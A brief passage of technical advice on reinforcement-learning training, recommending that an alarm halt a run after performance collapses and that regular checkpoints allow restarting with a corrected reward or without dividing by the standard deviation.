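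An alarm should stop the run immediately, since removing the cause after a collapse didn't restore the performance of Wang's agent. Regular checkpoints let the designer restart from before the decline, with a corrected reward or without dividing by the standard deviation.
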